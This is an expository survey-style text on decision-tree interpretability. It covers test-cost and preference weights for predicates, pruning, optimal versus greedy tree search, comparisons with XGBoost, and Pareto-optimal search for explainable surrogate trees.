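Turney took his prices from a 1992 publication of the Ontario Ministry of Health. In the Heart Disease data set, age, sex, type of chest pain and resting blood pressure cost a nominal $1 each, a resting electrocardiogram costs $15.50, and measuring the patient's maximum heart rate costs $102.90. Joshi and colleagues use the same data set but give all 11 attributes they include a weight of 3, so asking a patient's age counts as much as giving an exercise test.

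The price of a test can also depend on the tests before it. The first of three measurements taken during exercise costs $87.30, and the other two cost $1 each because the patient is already exercising. Similarly, a reader who has worked out one exercise measurement may find the next one easier to understand. A fixed weight per predicate can't represent this, but searches for the best possible tree can handle it. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) includes test costs that change according to the tests already selected.

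Prices have the advantage that somebody has measured them, on a scale where $2 is twice $1, but they are a poor guide to comprehension. In Turney's diabetes data, the "diabetes pedigree function" costs $1 and the glucose tolerance test costs $17.61, yet patients are more likely to have heard of the glucose test.

### Bans and priorities

A user may want to exclude a predicate altogether, which no finite weight can guarantee. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) compares several ways to express such preferences. It concerns explanations of single predictions, where many different sets of attribute values may each guarantee the same output, but the same methods would work for whole trees.

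The simplest way is to ban certain attributes. A ban suits attributes that people can't interpret or act on, and protected characteristics such as those covered by discrimination law. It can be too strict, though. The software library PyXAI includes this option, and *Preferences*, in its documentation, warns that sometimes no explanation remains.

Another option is to sort the attributes into ranks and forbid compensation between ranks. If clouds had a lower rank than time and position, a tree without clouds would beat any tree with clouds, however many time predicates the first contained. Under the explainability score, five time predicates count against a tree more than one clouds predicate does, so a tree without clouds can lose to a tree with clouds if it has enough time predicates.

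The remaining option is to add up the weights of the predicates in an explanation. *On Preferred Abductive Explanations* treats weights as penalties and looks for the lowest total. Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, in *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, treat them as benefits and look for the highest. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns under 35,000 a year and has failed to repay an earlier loan. The unpaid loan and any two of the other facts are enough to explain the rejection. The banker would rather not mention age, since the applicant can't change it, and sets the weights at 5 for the contract, 1 for age, 8 for income and 4 for the unpaid loan. The explanation without age has the highest total, 17, while the other two have 13 and 10.

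Adding up benefits works well here because all three explanations have the same length. When lengths differ, the sum can favour the longer explanation. For example, an explanation that needed only the applicant's income would total 8, while one that needed both the contract and the unpaid loan would total 9. The explainability score avoids this problem by also rewarding unused nodes.

### Where could the weights come from?

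Torfah and colleagues let the user set the weights. They acknowledge that explainability measures often only approximate the user's subjective preferences, which is part of their case for showing people a range of trees instead of one. But most users would struggle to say whether a clouds predicate should have a weight of 1 or 2, so other researchers have looked for ways to determine the weights.

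Bounia and colleagues had no user preferences to work with, so they took weights from existing measures. Several of these, including SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each attribute contributes to a prediction. PyXAI offers some of the same options. These estimates of contribution are easy to compute, but they don't measure how well a reader understands an attribute. An attribute can have a large effect on the output and still be meaningless to the reader, like the indecipherable sensor code in the earlier example.

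Word frequency comes closer to measuring comprehension. PyXAI can favour attributes whose names contain common words, on the grounds that people are more likely to understand them. But a common word can have a technical meaning. In the Heart Disease data, "slope" refers to the slope of the peak exercise ST segment, part of an electrocardiogram. Word frequency wouldn't help at all with the Yeast data, where attributes have names like "gvh" and "mcg". Anyone could also improve a tree's score by renaming its attributes.

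People may mistake a familiar name for a clear one. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) discusses the *recognition heuristic*, the tendency to rate something more highly because one has heard of it. When people judged which of two cities was larger and knew only one of the names, they picked that one at a median rate of 93%. The review suggests that readers may likewise prefer rules containing attributes they recognise, and that even experts may do so without understanding the attribute. If so, weights based on people's stated preferences would partly measure familiarity.

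Asking people to rate individual attributes is at least practical. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected 902 judgments from paid online workers about the relevance of attributes and conditions in rules on subjects such as poisonous mushrooms and traffic accidents. Workers rated attributes, such as the colour of a mushroom's veil, separately from specific conditions, such as the veil being white. The explainability score cannot use the ratings of conditions, because it gives a predicate the same weight whichever branch a case takes.

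These ratings were meant to test for a link with how plausible people found a rule, which is different from how well they understood it. The diabetes rule about fungal nail infections was easy to read and turned out to be informative, but it looked implausible, so a score based on plausibility would have penalised it.

### Weights measured on people

The most direct attempt to measure weights concerns mathematical formulas. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) ran an online survey with 334 responses. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions, four on a formula's output or graph and four on how a formula behaves when one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

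Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by the features of the formulas, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the results. As a percentage, the estimated interpretability of a formula is

79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × compositions

Size counts all variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and cosines, and a composition is one of these applied directly to another. The formula x + y has three symbols and scores 78.0, while sin x has two and scores 74.8. A score that only counted symbols would reverse this ranking.

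This estimate is also a weighted count, but the weights come from people's performance. An extra sine lowers the estimate by 4.1 points and an extra plus sign by 0.7, not counting the effect of whatever is added, so the type of operation matters more than the number of symbols. The last term also depends on how the parts are arranged. The explainability score has no such term, although some pairs of predicates may well be harder to follow when one comes right after the other.

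The exact numbers are less reliable, because the model explains only about half of the variation between groups, it was fitted to just 73 groups, and many respondents came from university departments or an online forum about mathematics. The model was still useful in practice when Virgolin and colleagues used it to search for formulas on 13 prediction problems. Their formulas were as accurate as those from a search that simply minimised size, or significantly more accurate, at the same position in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

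A single set of weights may not suit everyone, so Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, collect feedback from one user while the search is running. The user answers questions about the models whose estimated interpretability is most uncertain, which keeps the number of questions down. The search then uses the answers to favour models that suit this user.

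*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) takes a similar approach and also checks the weights it learns. Users rate models as helpful or unhelpful, and the program estimates how much each design choice contributes to a good rating. The estimates stabilized and matched the ratings closely, but it remained unclear whether the ratings reflected what users needed to interpret a model. The 2020 survey has less of this problem because it checked whether people's answers were right. None of these works has run such a check on the predicates in trees, which could be done by giving people one predicate at a time and recording how often and how quickly they choose the correct branch.

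## How much accuracy does a smaller tree give up?

The scores described so far apply to finished trees. During training, an algorithm also has to decide whether to add another leaf, usually by counting each leaf as a certain number of extra errors. How much accuracy people lose by requiring a small tree depends partly on the data and partly on how thoroughly the algorithm searches for a good one.

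### Pruning

CART first grows a large tree and then removes the parts that help least. Its method, *cost-complexity pruning*, gives every tree a cost:

error rate + α × number of leaves

Here α is the penalty for each leaf. Suppose α is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases. Each error adds 0.001 to the objective and each leaf adds 0.01, so a new leaf must remove at least 10 errors to avoid increasing the objective.

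Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cases are positive and CART has grown a tree with four yes-or-no predicates. A is at the top, B and C are directly below it, and D is below B. With no predicates, the tree would label every case negative and make 300 errors. A removes 150 of these errors, B removes 40, C removes 12 and D removes 4. CART prunes the predicate that removes the fewest errors per leaf, then repeats the calculation on the remaining tree.

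| Last predicate pruned | Leaves | Errors | Accuracy | Lowest cost when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 94 | 90.6% | below 0.004 |
| D | 4 | 98 | 90.2% | 0.004 to 0.012 |
| C | 3 | 110 | 89.0% | 0.012 to 0.040 |
| B | 2 | 150 | 85.0% | 0.040 to 0.150 |
| A | 1 | 300 | 70.0% | above 0.150 |

With α at 0.01, the five trees cost 0.144, 0.138, 0.140, 0.170 and 0.310, so CART keeps the one with four leaves.

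Growing the tree before pruning it helps because some predicates are useful only in combination. If one predicate removes no errors but the predicate below it removes 50, the pair adds two leaves and removes 25 errors per added leaf, so CART would keep both. An algorithm that stopped as soon as a predicate removed too few errors to justify its added leaf would never reach the second.

The penalty per leaf, α, also limits the size of the tree, sometimes more than the user intends. With two classes, a single leaf is wrong on at most half the cases, so its error plus penalty is at most 0.5 + α. If α is 0.01, a tree with more than 51 leaves has a higher total than that even if it makes no errors. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, criticise an earlier experiment that set α to 1/n to get trees with up to n leaves. With n = 10, a perfect tree with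 ten leaves would have a total of 1, while a single leaf would have at most 0.6 and so would be preferred.

Most people choose α by cross-validation, training on part of the data and keeping the value that is most accurate on the rest. This finds the tree that predicts best, which may be too large to read. Van der Linden and colleagues tried choosing the largest α whose error was close to the lowest. This gave much smaller trees on noisy data but significantly reduced accuracy in other experiments. Balcan and Sharma (2024), in *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, instead learn α from several data sets in the same field, and they also study an objective that includes explainability.

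In *Trading accuracy for simplicity in decision trees* (1994), Bohanec and Bratko simplified trees to make them easier for people to understand. They started with a tree that defined a concept exactly and looked for the smallest pruned version that was still accurate enough. Their algorithm finds the most accurate pruned tree of each size, while cost-complexity pruning can skip some sizes.

### What greedy training misses

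Pruning only removes parts of a tree, so it can't replace a poor predicate at the top. CART is *greedy*, meaning it chooses each predicate without considering which ones could follow it.

*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how this fails. In terms of the light described earlier, suppose there are two switches, the light is on when exactly one of them is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing either switch alone leaves two groups, and the light is on half the time in each, so neither test seems to help. Testing both gives a perfect tree with four leaves. If the data also contain an irrelevant attribute that happens to match the light slightly more than half the time, a greedy algorithm will test that attribute first.

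Greedy algorithms use Gini impurity instead of counting errors because a useful split often leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose 20 cases in a group of 100 are positive, and a predicate splits the group into two halves, one with no positives and one with all 20. A tree that labels both halves negative still makes 20 errors, but the average impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24. An algorithm that considers whole trees doesn't need to substitute impurity for errors. Van der Linden and colleagues found that trees with the lowest possible impurity did significantly worse on new cases than trees chosen for their accuracy on the training data.

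Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedily trained tree is barely more accurate than a coin toss, while their own method finds a nearly perfect tree under the same limit.

The loss is usually smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data from random trees of depth three. Given more than 1,000 training cases, CART reached 100% accuracy, but it used 11 leaves where eight were enough. With a depth limit, its accuracy levelled off at 98% however many cases it had, and it could not recover the original tree even with a limit of four. Adding irrelevant attributes made CART's trees larger and less accurate, but had no such effect on the optimal trees.

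### Finding the best small tree

An *optimal* tree has the lowest cost of any tree within a size limit. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can find one quickly on every data set unless P = NP. Checking every tree is impractical even for small problems. With 100 yes-or-no predicates, there are 100^15, or 10^30, ways to fill the 15 internal nodes of a full tree of depth four.

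*Dynamic programming* makes the search much shorter by solving each part of the problem once and storing the answer. Once the top predicate has split the cases into two groups, the best tree for one group doesn't depend on the tree for the other. The lowest cost for a group S with d levels left is therefore

C(S, d) = the smaller of e(S) and min over f of [λ + C(S with f, d − 1) + C(S without f, d − 1)]

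where e(S) is the number of errors if S becomes a leaf, f is a predicate, and λ is the price of a predicate, measured in errors. When no levels are left, C(S, 0) = e(S). *Literati* uses a recursion of this form for trees with richer predicates.

The order of the predicates doesn't affect which cases end up in a group. Patients who are over 60 and smoke form the same group whether the tree tests age or smoking first, so the algorithm needs to solve that group only once for a given number of remaining levels. In the example with 100 predicates, choosing four predicates and an answer to each gives only about 63 million possible groups, which a computer can handle.

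*Branch-and-bound* reduces the work further. As *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains, the algorithm calculates a bound on the best result that a set of trees could achieve, and discards the whole set if that bound is worse than a tree it already has. Some of these bounds are easy to derive:

- If a group would have 8 errors as a leaf and a predicate costs 10, no predicate can be worth adding.
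- If the best possible result with predicate f at the top is worse than a result already found with predicate g, the algorithm can discard every tree that starts with f.
- Suppose the best tree so far makes 100 errors, and the best tree starting with "age over 40?" makes 130. Zou and colleagues prove that moving the threshold can't reduce the errors by more than the number of cases that change branches. The algorithm can therefore skip any other age threshold that moves 30 cases or fewer.

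*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) traces the dynamic programming approach to DL8, a 2007 program. Its successor, DL8.5, added branch-and-bound in 2020. The number of predicates still limits the search. Van der Linden and colleagues found that they could practically search for optimal trees of depth four with about 250 yes-or-no predicates for 100,000 cases, or 150 for a million. A single numerical attribute can supply many predicates, one for each threshold, so most programs consider only a few thresholds per attribute. The tree they find is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds.

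### How much better are optimal trees?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART on new cases, but a 2021 comparison by Zharmagambetov and colleagues often found CART more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to size limits. Bertsimas and Dunn gave both methods the same depth limit, while Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to a depth of 30 and used a size penalty so high that one of the optimal methods averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set.

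Van der Linden and colleagues then ran their own comparison of optimal trees and CART on 109 real data sets with two classes, choosing the tree size for both methods by cross-validation. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. On average, then, searching for the optimal tree improved accuracy nearly as much as letting CART grow larger trees.

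The averages come from fairly small problems, with at most 100,000 cases, 50 attributes and eight numerical attributes. Van der Linden and colleagues also varied the number of training cases on three larger data sets. With 10,000 cases from one of them, Electricity, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred. But as the training sets grew, CART without a depth limit kept improving, and its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. An eight-leaf tree can't keep improving with more data once the algorithm has found the best eight leaves.

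Noise has the opposite effect. When van der Linden and colleagues gave a large share of the artificial training cases the wrong label, CART without a depth limit grew much larger trees and was less accurate than either method with a limit. They also tested the old worry that optimal trees overfit because the search is so thorough. The trees did overfit on small samples when they fixed the depth without cross-validation, but not when they tuned the size.

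### Faster searches

Since 2025, researchers have made the search much faster, mostly by giving up the guarantee of finding the very best tree. Babbar and colleagues looked at large sets of near-optimal trees and found that the predicates near the leaves were usually the ones a greedy algorithm would have picked. A careful search therefore matters most near the top. Their algorithm SPLIT works as follows:

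1. Consider every combination of predicates for the top few levels, and complete each one greedily.
2. Keep the top levels of the tree with the lowest cost.
3. Replace each greedy part below with an optimal one.

On a data set of bike rentals in Washington, with a depth limit of five, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT, an earlier optimal method, took about 1,000. Their trees had similar loss on new cases. A simpler version called LicketySPLIT searches only one level ahead and repeats this at each node. It took about a second, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of predicates.

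Zou and colleagues designed their method for deeper trees and much larger data sets. It evaluates a threshold at the top by the CART trees that would grow below it, then moves down the tree and re-optimises each part. On eight data sets with between 10,000 and 60 million cases, trees of depth eight built this way were on average 3.66 percentage points more accurate than CART on new cases. The method guarantees an optimal tree only at depth two, but at depth three its training accuracy was on average 0.58 points below the optimum on 42 small data sets. A tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, so the method can produce a more accurate tree that is still too large for anyone to check.

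A dynamic programming search may also run out of time. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning* points out that stopping it early can leave an incomplete tree that is worse than a greedy one. "Anytime" algorithms avoid this by finding good trees early and improving them for as long as the user will wait.

### The gap to larger models

A better search makes small trees more competitive with large trees, but the most accurate models for tabular data are usually not single trees. XGBoost, a widely used program, builds a *boosted ensemble*. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) compares XGBoost with single trees from a version of LicketySPLIT on 25 data sets. XGBoost was allowed between 100 and 1,200 trees. The table shows average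 accuracy on new cases for ten of the data sets.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Single tree | XGBoost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | whether someone has visited at least two doctors | 80.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 |
| Credit | default on a credit card payment | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0.1 |
| Compas | reoffending within two years | 67.3% | 67.6% | 0.3 |
| Heloc | risk on a home equity loan | 70.5% | 71.2% | 0.6 |
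| Adult | income above $50,000 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 |
| Bike | above-median demand for rental bikes | 93.5% | 95.0% | 1.5 |
| Spambase | whether an email is spam | 92.5% | 95.3% | 2.7 |
| Wine | a quality rating of at least 7 | 83.4% | 88.6% | 5.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | whether a player has won | 93.8% | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Rl | a label supplied with the data | 76.1% | 82.8% | 6.6 |

The median gap over all 25 data sets was one point. XGBoost led the single tree by less than a point, or not at all, on 12 of them and by more than two points on eight. The two results most favourable to single trees are weak evidence because the data sets are small. For example, the tree was 5.5 points ahead on a coupon data set with only 108 cases.

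These gaps may understate how much accuracy a readable tree gives up, because the single trees could be up to ten levels deep. A single tree can match XGBoost without being small. On Monk2, one of the data sets with no gap, both methods were right every time. The label there is positive if exactly two of six attributes have the value 1, and a tree that applies this rule by testing whether each attribute is 1 needs 41 leaves.

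XGBoost may also be too weak a benchmark on small data sets, where a tree that matches it could still be less accurate than the best model available. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without retraining. TabPFN outperformed tuned boosted ensembles on data sets with up to 10,000 cases.

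### Using a larger model only for the hard cases

Most cases in a data set are easier to classify than the average suggests, so a small tree may be enough for them. Heile and colleagues apply this idea in their *multistage defer trees*. Some leaves assign a class as usual, but others pass the case to a second tree, which may pass it on again. Any case that no tree classifies goes to a black box such as XGBoost.

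Training minimizes the number of errors plus a penalty for each predicate and a penalty η for each case sent to the black box. If η is 0.05, sending 100 cases to the black box counts as much as five errors. This is worthwhile if the black box makes at least five fewer errors on those cases than a leaf would.

The second tree receives all the passed-on cases, whichever leaf they came from. One predicate can then serve several leaves of the first tree but count only once towards the size, much as branches share nodes in a decision diagram. After each stage, Heile and colleagues retrain the black box and give more weight to the cases that reach it and to similar ones. If they trained it on the passed-on cases alone, it might overfit them.

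Sending at most 25% of cases to XGBoost raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.9% on Wine and from 88.9% to 91.0% on California, a data set on house prices. XGBoost alone reached 88.6% and 91.0%. On Rl, accuracy was 79.7%, still three points below XGBoost's. Coming within two points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets required sending it about 40% of cases on some of them.

The people whose cases reach the black box benefit very little. On the Adult data, XGBoost applies more than 4,000 predicates on average to each case passed to it, even after Heile and colleagues simplify it. People are also most likely to want explanations for these cases, because the model gets them wrong more often. With a single defer tree on the Bike data, the error rate was 1.6% for cases that the tree classified and 14.9% for the others. A model can therefore have high average accuracy and a high share of readable predictions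 but still provide poor explanations for the hardest cases.

### Is there always a trade-off?

On the training data, lowering the size limit can never improve the best possible accuracy. Every tree with at most eight leaves also has at most 16, so the best tree under the higher limit makes no more errors than the best under the lower one. For some patterns, smaller trees also inevitably lose accuracy on new cases. For the light with ten switches, if all combinations are equally common, a leaf is right only half the time unless its path tests every switch. The best tree with 513 leaves, about half as many as a perfect tree needs, is therefore right only 75% of the time.

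Rudin and colleagues accept that such patterns exist but reject the assumption that readable models are generally less accurate. Their argument starts from the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose performance is within a small margin of the best. Real data often contain too little information to single out one model, so this set can be very large. A large and varied set is more likely to include a simple model, which would be almost as accurate as the best one. The argument is stronger for noisy data, because small differences between models stop mattering when much of the outcome can't be predicted from the data.

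The results for Compas, Credit and Heloc fit this account well. Loan defaults and reoffending depend on many things the data doesn't record, and XGBoost gains less than a point on each dataset. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, the board determines the answer exactly, but a single tree has to check for several possible winning lines repeatedly on different branches.

The argument depends on which models the set includes, though. Babbar and colleagues computed Rashomon sets for trees of depth five or less, with a margin of 0.01 in cost, and found at least 850 trees for Spambase but only 27 for Compas. Yet the single tree in Heile and colleagues' comparison was 2.7 points behind XGBoost on Spambase and only 0.3 behind on Compas. Hundreds of small trees can be nearly as good as the best small tree without any of them matching the best model of any kind. The argument holds only if the Rashomon set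 is large among all the models under consideration, including the complex ones, which is much harder to measure.

Rudin and colleagues also object to comparing accuracy on fixed data sets. Analysts look at a model, notice something wrong, correct the data or add an attribute, and train again. A readable model makes this easier, so it may end up more accurate than a black box that nobody could examine. For example, the physician's explanation of the odd rule about fungal nail infections could have led the analysts to add an attribute for recent visits to a doctor. Benchmarks like those above miss any such gain, since every method gets the same attributes and only one attempt. But analysts can also use a readable model to improve the data and then train a black box on the result, so the objection doesn't settle which kind of model is more accurate.

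An accuracy gap would be evidence of a real trade-off if it remained after a near-optimal search, exceeded the variation between random splits of the data, and persisted or grew with more training cases. The Wine and Rl results already meet the first two conditions. Rudin and colleagues' view would be supported if trees with a strict limit, such as 16 leaves, matched the best black box on the problems where people most need explanations, including medical and lending decisions. Testing their point about revising the data requires a different experiment, in which one team of analysts works with readable models and another with black boxes. Both teams could change the attributes as they go, and their final models would be tested on the same new cases.

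## How are the best compromises between accuracy and explainability found?

The training methods described so far return one tree for each size limit or penalty. Torfah et al. and Joshi et al. instead search for a set of trees that balance accuracy and the explainability score in different ways, and let the user choose among them. Their trees are surrogates for a black-box model, so "accuracy" here means fidelity to that model.

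### Pareto-optimality

Torfah and colleagues published three diagrams for the aircraft monitor:

| Predicates | Accuracy | Explainability score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Starting distance, time | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Clouds, two of time, two of starting distance | 0.94 | 0.71 |

One tree *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A tree is *Pareto-optimal* if no allowed tree dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal trees form the *Pareto front*. None of these three diagrams dominates another, because each step down the table raises accuracy and lowers the score. The second diagram would dominate a diagram with an accuracy of 0.85 and a score of 0.80, so anyone who cared only about these two measures could ignore the dominated diagram.

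The definition doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal diagram to use. Moving from the first to the second raises accuracy by 0.29 and lowers explainability by 0.06, while moving from the second to the third raises accuracy by only 0.04 and lowers explainability by 0.18. Most people would probably choose the second, but they need to see the alternatives to know that they prefer it.

### Why weighted sums miss some trees

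Most training programs combine the two measures into one number, as CART does when it adds a penalty for each leaf to the error rate. For the aircraft, the total could be r × accuracy + explainability score, where r is the importance of accuracy relative to explainability. The total is highest for the diagram with only the time predicate if r is below about 0.21, for the diagram with two predicates if r is between 0.21 and 4.5, and for the diagram with five predicates if r is above 4.5. Maximizing the total for one value of r from each range would therefore find all three diagrams.

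Now suppose there were a fourth diagram with an accuracy of 0.70 and a score of 0.92. None of the others dominates it, so it is Pareto-optimal. To have a higher total than the time diagram, it needs

0.70r + 0.92 > 0.61r + 0.95, so r must be above 0.33.

To have a higher total than the diagram with two predicates, it needs

0.70r + 0.92 > 0.90r + 0.89, so r must be below 0.15.

No value of r meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects the fourth diagram. On a graph of the two measures, the diagram lies just below the straight line between its neighbours. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that weighted sums can miss such parts of a front and gives an example from a small regression problem. Cost-complexity pruning skips some tree sizes for the same reason.

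This doesn't matter to someone whose preferences are a weighted sum, but people often have a minimum in mind. For a user who wants the most explainable diagram with an accuracy of at least 0.65, the best choice is the fourth one, which a program that used weighted sums would never offer.

Torfah and colleagues also object that there are infinitely many weights to try. This argument is weaker, because with finitely many trees the best-scoring tree changes at only finitely many weights, such as 0.21 and 4.5 here.

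### Turning the search into a logic problem

A *satisfiability solver*, or SAT solver, takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. In *weighted maximum satisfiability* (MaxSAT), some conditions are hard, and the solver must meet all of them. The others are soft. Each soft condition has a weight, and the solver maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it meets.

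Torfah and colleagues use this to find diagrams. The user chooses the predicates and the largest number of nodes, which was seven in the experiments. The formula then has four parts:

1. **Structure (hard).** For each node and predicate, a variable is true if the node has that predicate, and every node must have exactly one. Other variables record where each branch leads. The nodes are numbered, and a branch can only lead to a leaf or to a node with a higher number, which prevents loops.
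2. **Samples (hard).** For each node and sample, a variable is true if the sample would get from that node to a leaf with the black box's output. For the top node, this means that the diagram and the black box agree on the sample.
3. **Accuracy (soft).** Each sample on which they agree adds a weight of 1. Users can give some samples a higher weight if they matter more.
4. **Explainability (soft).** Each unused node and each predicate in use adds its reward from the explainability score.

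With 333 samples and seven nodes, the second part needs more than 2,300 variables. This number grows in proportion to the number of samples, so large datasets require a lot of computation.

The solver's answer is always Pareto-optimal, since any diagram that dominated it would have a higher total. But the total is a weighted sum, so solving again with different weights would miss diagrams like the invented fourth one. Torfah and colleagues solve this by adding a hard condition that keeps the explainability score between two limits.

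### Splitting the search

If the algorithm had to choose among the four diagrams, with equal weight on the two measures, it would proceed as follows:

1. With no limits on the score, the solver returns the diagram with starting distance and time, which has the highest total (0.90 + 0.89 = 1.79).
2. Any other Pareto-optimal diagram must have either a score above 0.89 or an accuracy above 0.90. The algorithm searches above and below a score of 0.89 separately.
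3. Above 0.89, the invented diagram has a total of 1.62 and the time diagram has 1.56, so the solver returns the invented one. The algorithm splits this region again at 0.92. It finds the time diagram in the upper part and nothing in the lower part.
4. Below 0.89, the solver returns the diagram with five predicates.

The limits apply only to explainability, so the solver sometimes returns a diagram that isn't Pareto-optimal. For example, the search for scores below 0.89 might have returned a diagram with an accuracy of 0.88 and a score of 0.86, which the first solution dominates. The algorithm would discard it and continue with scores below 0.86. It can safely skip the gap between 0.86 and 0.89, because a diagram there with an accuracy above 0.90 would have had a higher total, so the solver would have returned it instead.

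Scores have a fixed number of decimal places, so the algorithm eventually runs out of regions to search. By then it has found one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of values. If several diagrams share the same pair, the user sees only one. Users can also steer the search by asking for a simpler or more accurate diagram after each solution.

### Results on three black boxes

Besides the aircraft monitor, Torfah and colleagues tested two neural networks. One, trained on 100,000 invented applicants, approves or denies bank loans. The other predicts whether a program can prove a mathematical formula. The researchers ran each test with two sample sizes.

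| Black box | Samples | Solutions examined | Pareto-optimal | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 338 | 20 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Theorem prover | 703 | 28 | 3 | 3.6 s | 18 s |
| Aircraft | 333 | 25 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Aircraft | 555 | 26 | 5 | 11 s | 617 s |
| Bank loans | 365 | 27 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Bank loans | 608 | 27 | 4 | 18 s | 1,299 s |

Most single solutions took under 20 seconds to find, but the slowest took more than 21 minutes. Along the fronts, the last gains in accuracy can come with a large loss of explainability. For the aircraft, the most accurate diagram had an accuracy of 0.954 but an explainability score below 0.4.

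The number of Pareto-optimal diagrams fell in all three cases when the sample size grew, which suggests that some of them had been on the Pareto front by luck. In the smaller aircraft run, four of the seven had accuracies of 0.945, 0.949, 0.95 and 0.954. One sample out of 333 changes accuracy by 0.003, so each diagram after the first beat the previous one by about one sample.

### A faster search with a weaker guarantee

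The 2021 method works only on small problems. Joshi and colleagues made the search faster by accepting trees that are only *locally Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no slightly better tree dominates them. The user defines "slightly" with two margins, which for the aircraft were 0.023 in accuracy and 5 points of explainability score (in the version without rescaling). A tree with an accuracy of 0.90 and a score of 14 is then locally Pareto-optimal if no tree with an accuracy of up to 0.923 and a score of up to 19 dominates it. A tree with an accuracy of 0.95 and the same score might still exist, because it would be outside the margins. If the program finds both, it drops the worse one.

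The program, ALPO, splits its time equally between two phases. The first is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds decision trees one step at a time. It starts with an empty position and fills it with a predicate, which creates a new empty position under each branch. Each of these gets either another predicate or a class. The program completes many trees at random, measures their accuracy and explainability, and returns more often to the early choices that led to good trees. It keeps a tree only as long as no other tree it has found dominates it.

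In the second phase, a SAT solver checks each of these trees by looking for one that dominates it within the margins. If there is one, it replaces the original and the solver checks again. Otherwise, the tree is verified. The solver only has to determine whether a slightly better tree exists, whereas in the 2021 method it had to find the best one.

Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with the 2021 tool, Synplicate, which they restricted to trees. Each program had 20 minutes. Synplicate finished on the aircraft and Balance Scale, and found 12 Pareto-optimal points across the two. ALPO's first phase found eight of the 12. On the aircraft, only one tree from this phase was not Pareto-optimal, and the solver replaced it with one that was.

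Synplicate returned nothing on Car Evaluation and Yeast, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and verified two of them. With a limit of five minutes, ALPO still produced some verified trees, while Synplicate found a single point on Balance Scale and nothing on Car Evaluation or Yeast. ALPO's main practical advantage is that it can be stopped early and still give useful results.

### Would dynamic programming do better?

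Car Evaluation and Yeast are small problems for the dynamic programming methods used to find optimal trees. Every predicate in them has the same weight, so with a budget of five nodes the front contains at most five points, one for the most accurate tree of each size from one to five internal nodes. Yeast has eight predicates with three answers each. On any path, each predicate is either unused or has one of its three answers, so there are at most 4^8, or 65,536, groups of cases to solve. Car Evaluation has at most 8,000. Programs for optimal trees handle millions of groups, so one of them could probably compute the exact front for both data sets well within 20 minutes, but Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO only with Synplicate.

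Dynamic programming can also produce fronts when the weights differ. STreeD, introduced in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, can handle several objectives at once. For each group of cases, such a program stores every combination of values that no other combination dominates, instead of a single best value. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses STreeD to compute complete fronts for trees up to a given depth. The trees recommend changes to help people reverse an unwanted decision, and the two objectives are the cost of the changes and how well they work.

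The method works only if the program can optimise each branch separately and combine the results. Accuracy and the explainability score both allow this, because errors add up over the leaves and the score is a fixed number minus a penalty for each node. Separate optimisation is harder with decision diagrams, where branches can share nodes. MaxSAT can handle diagrams, and it also works with any other measure that can be written as a logical formula.

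A front is also useful for checking simpler methods. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (2025) computes the fewest possible errors for each number of nodes pruned from a given tree, and compares this with the results of common pruning rules. In the three examples it plots, the rules could have removed more nodes with little loss of accuracy.

### How far can the accuracy figures be trusted?

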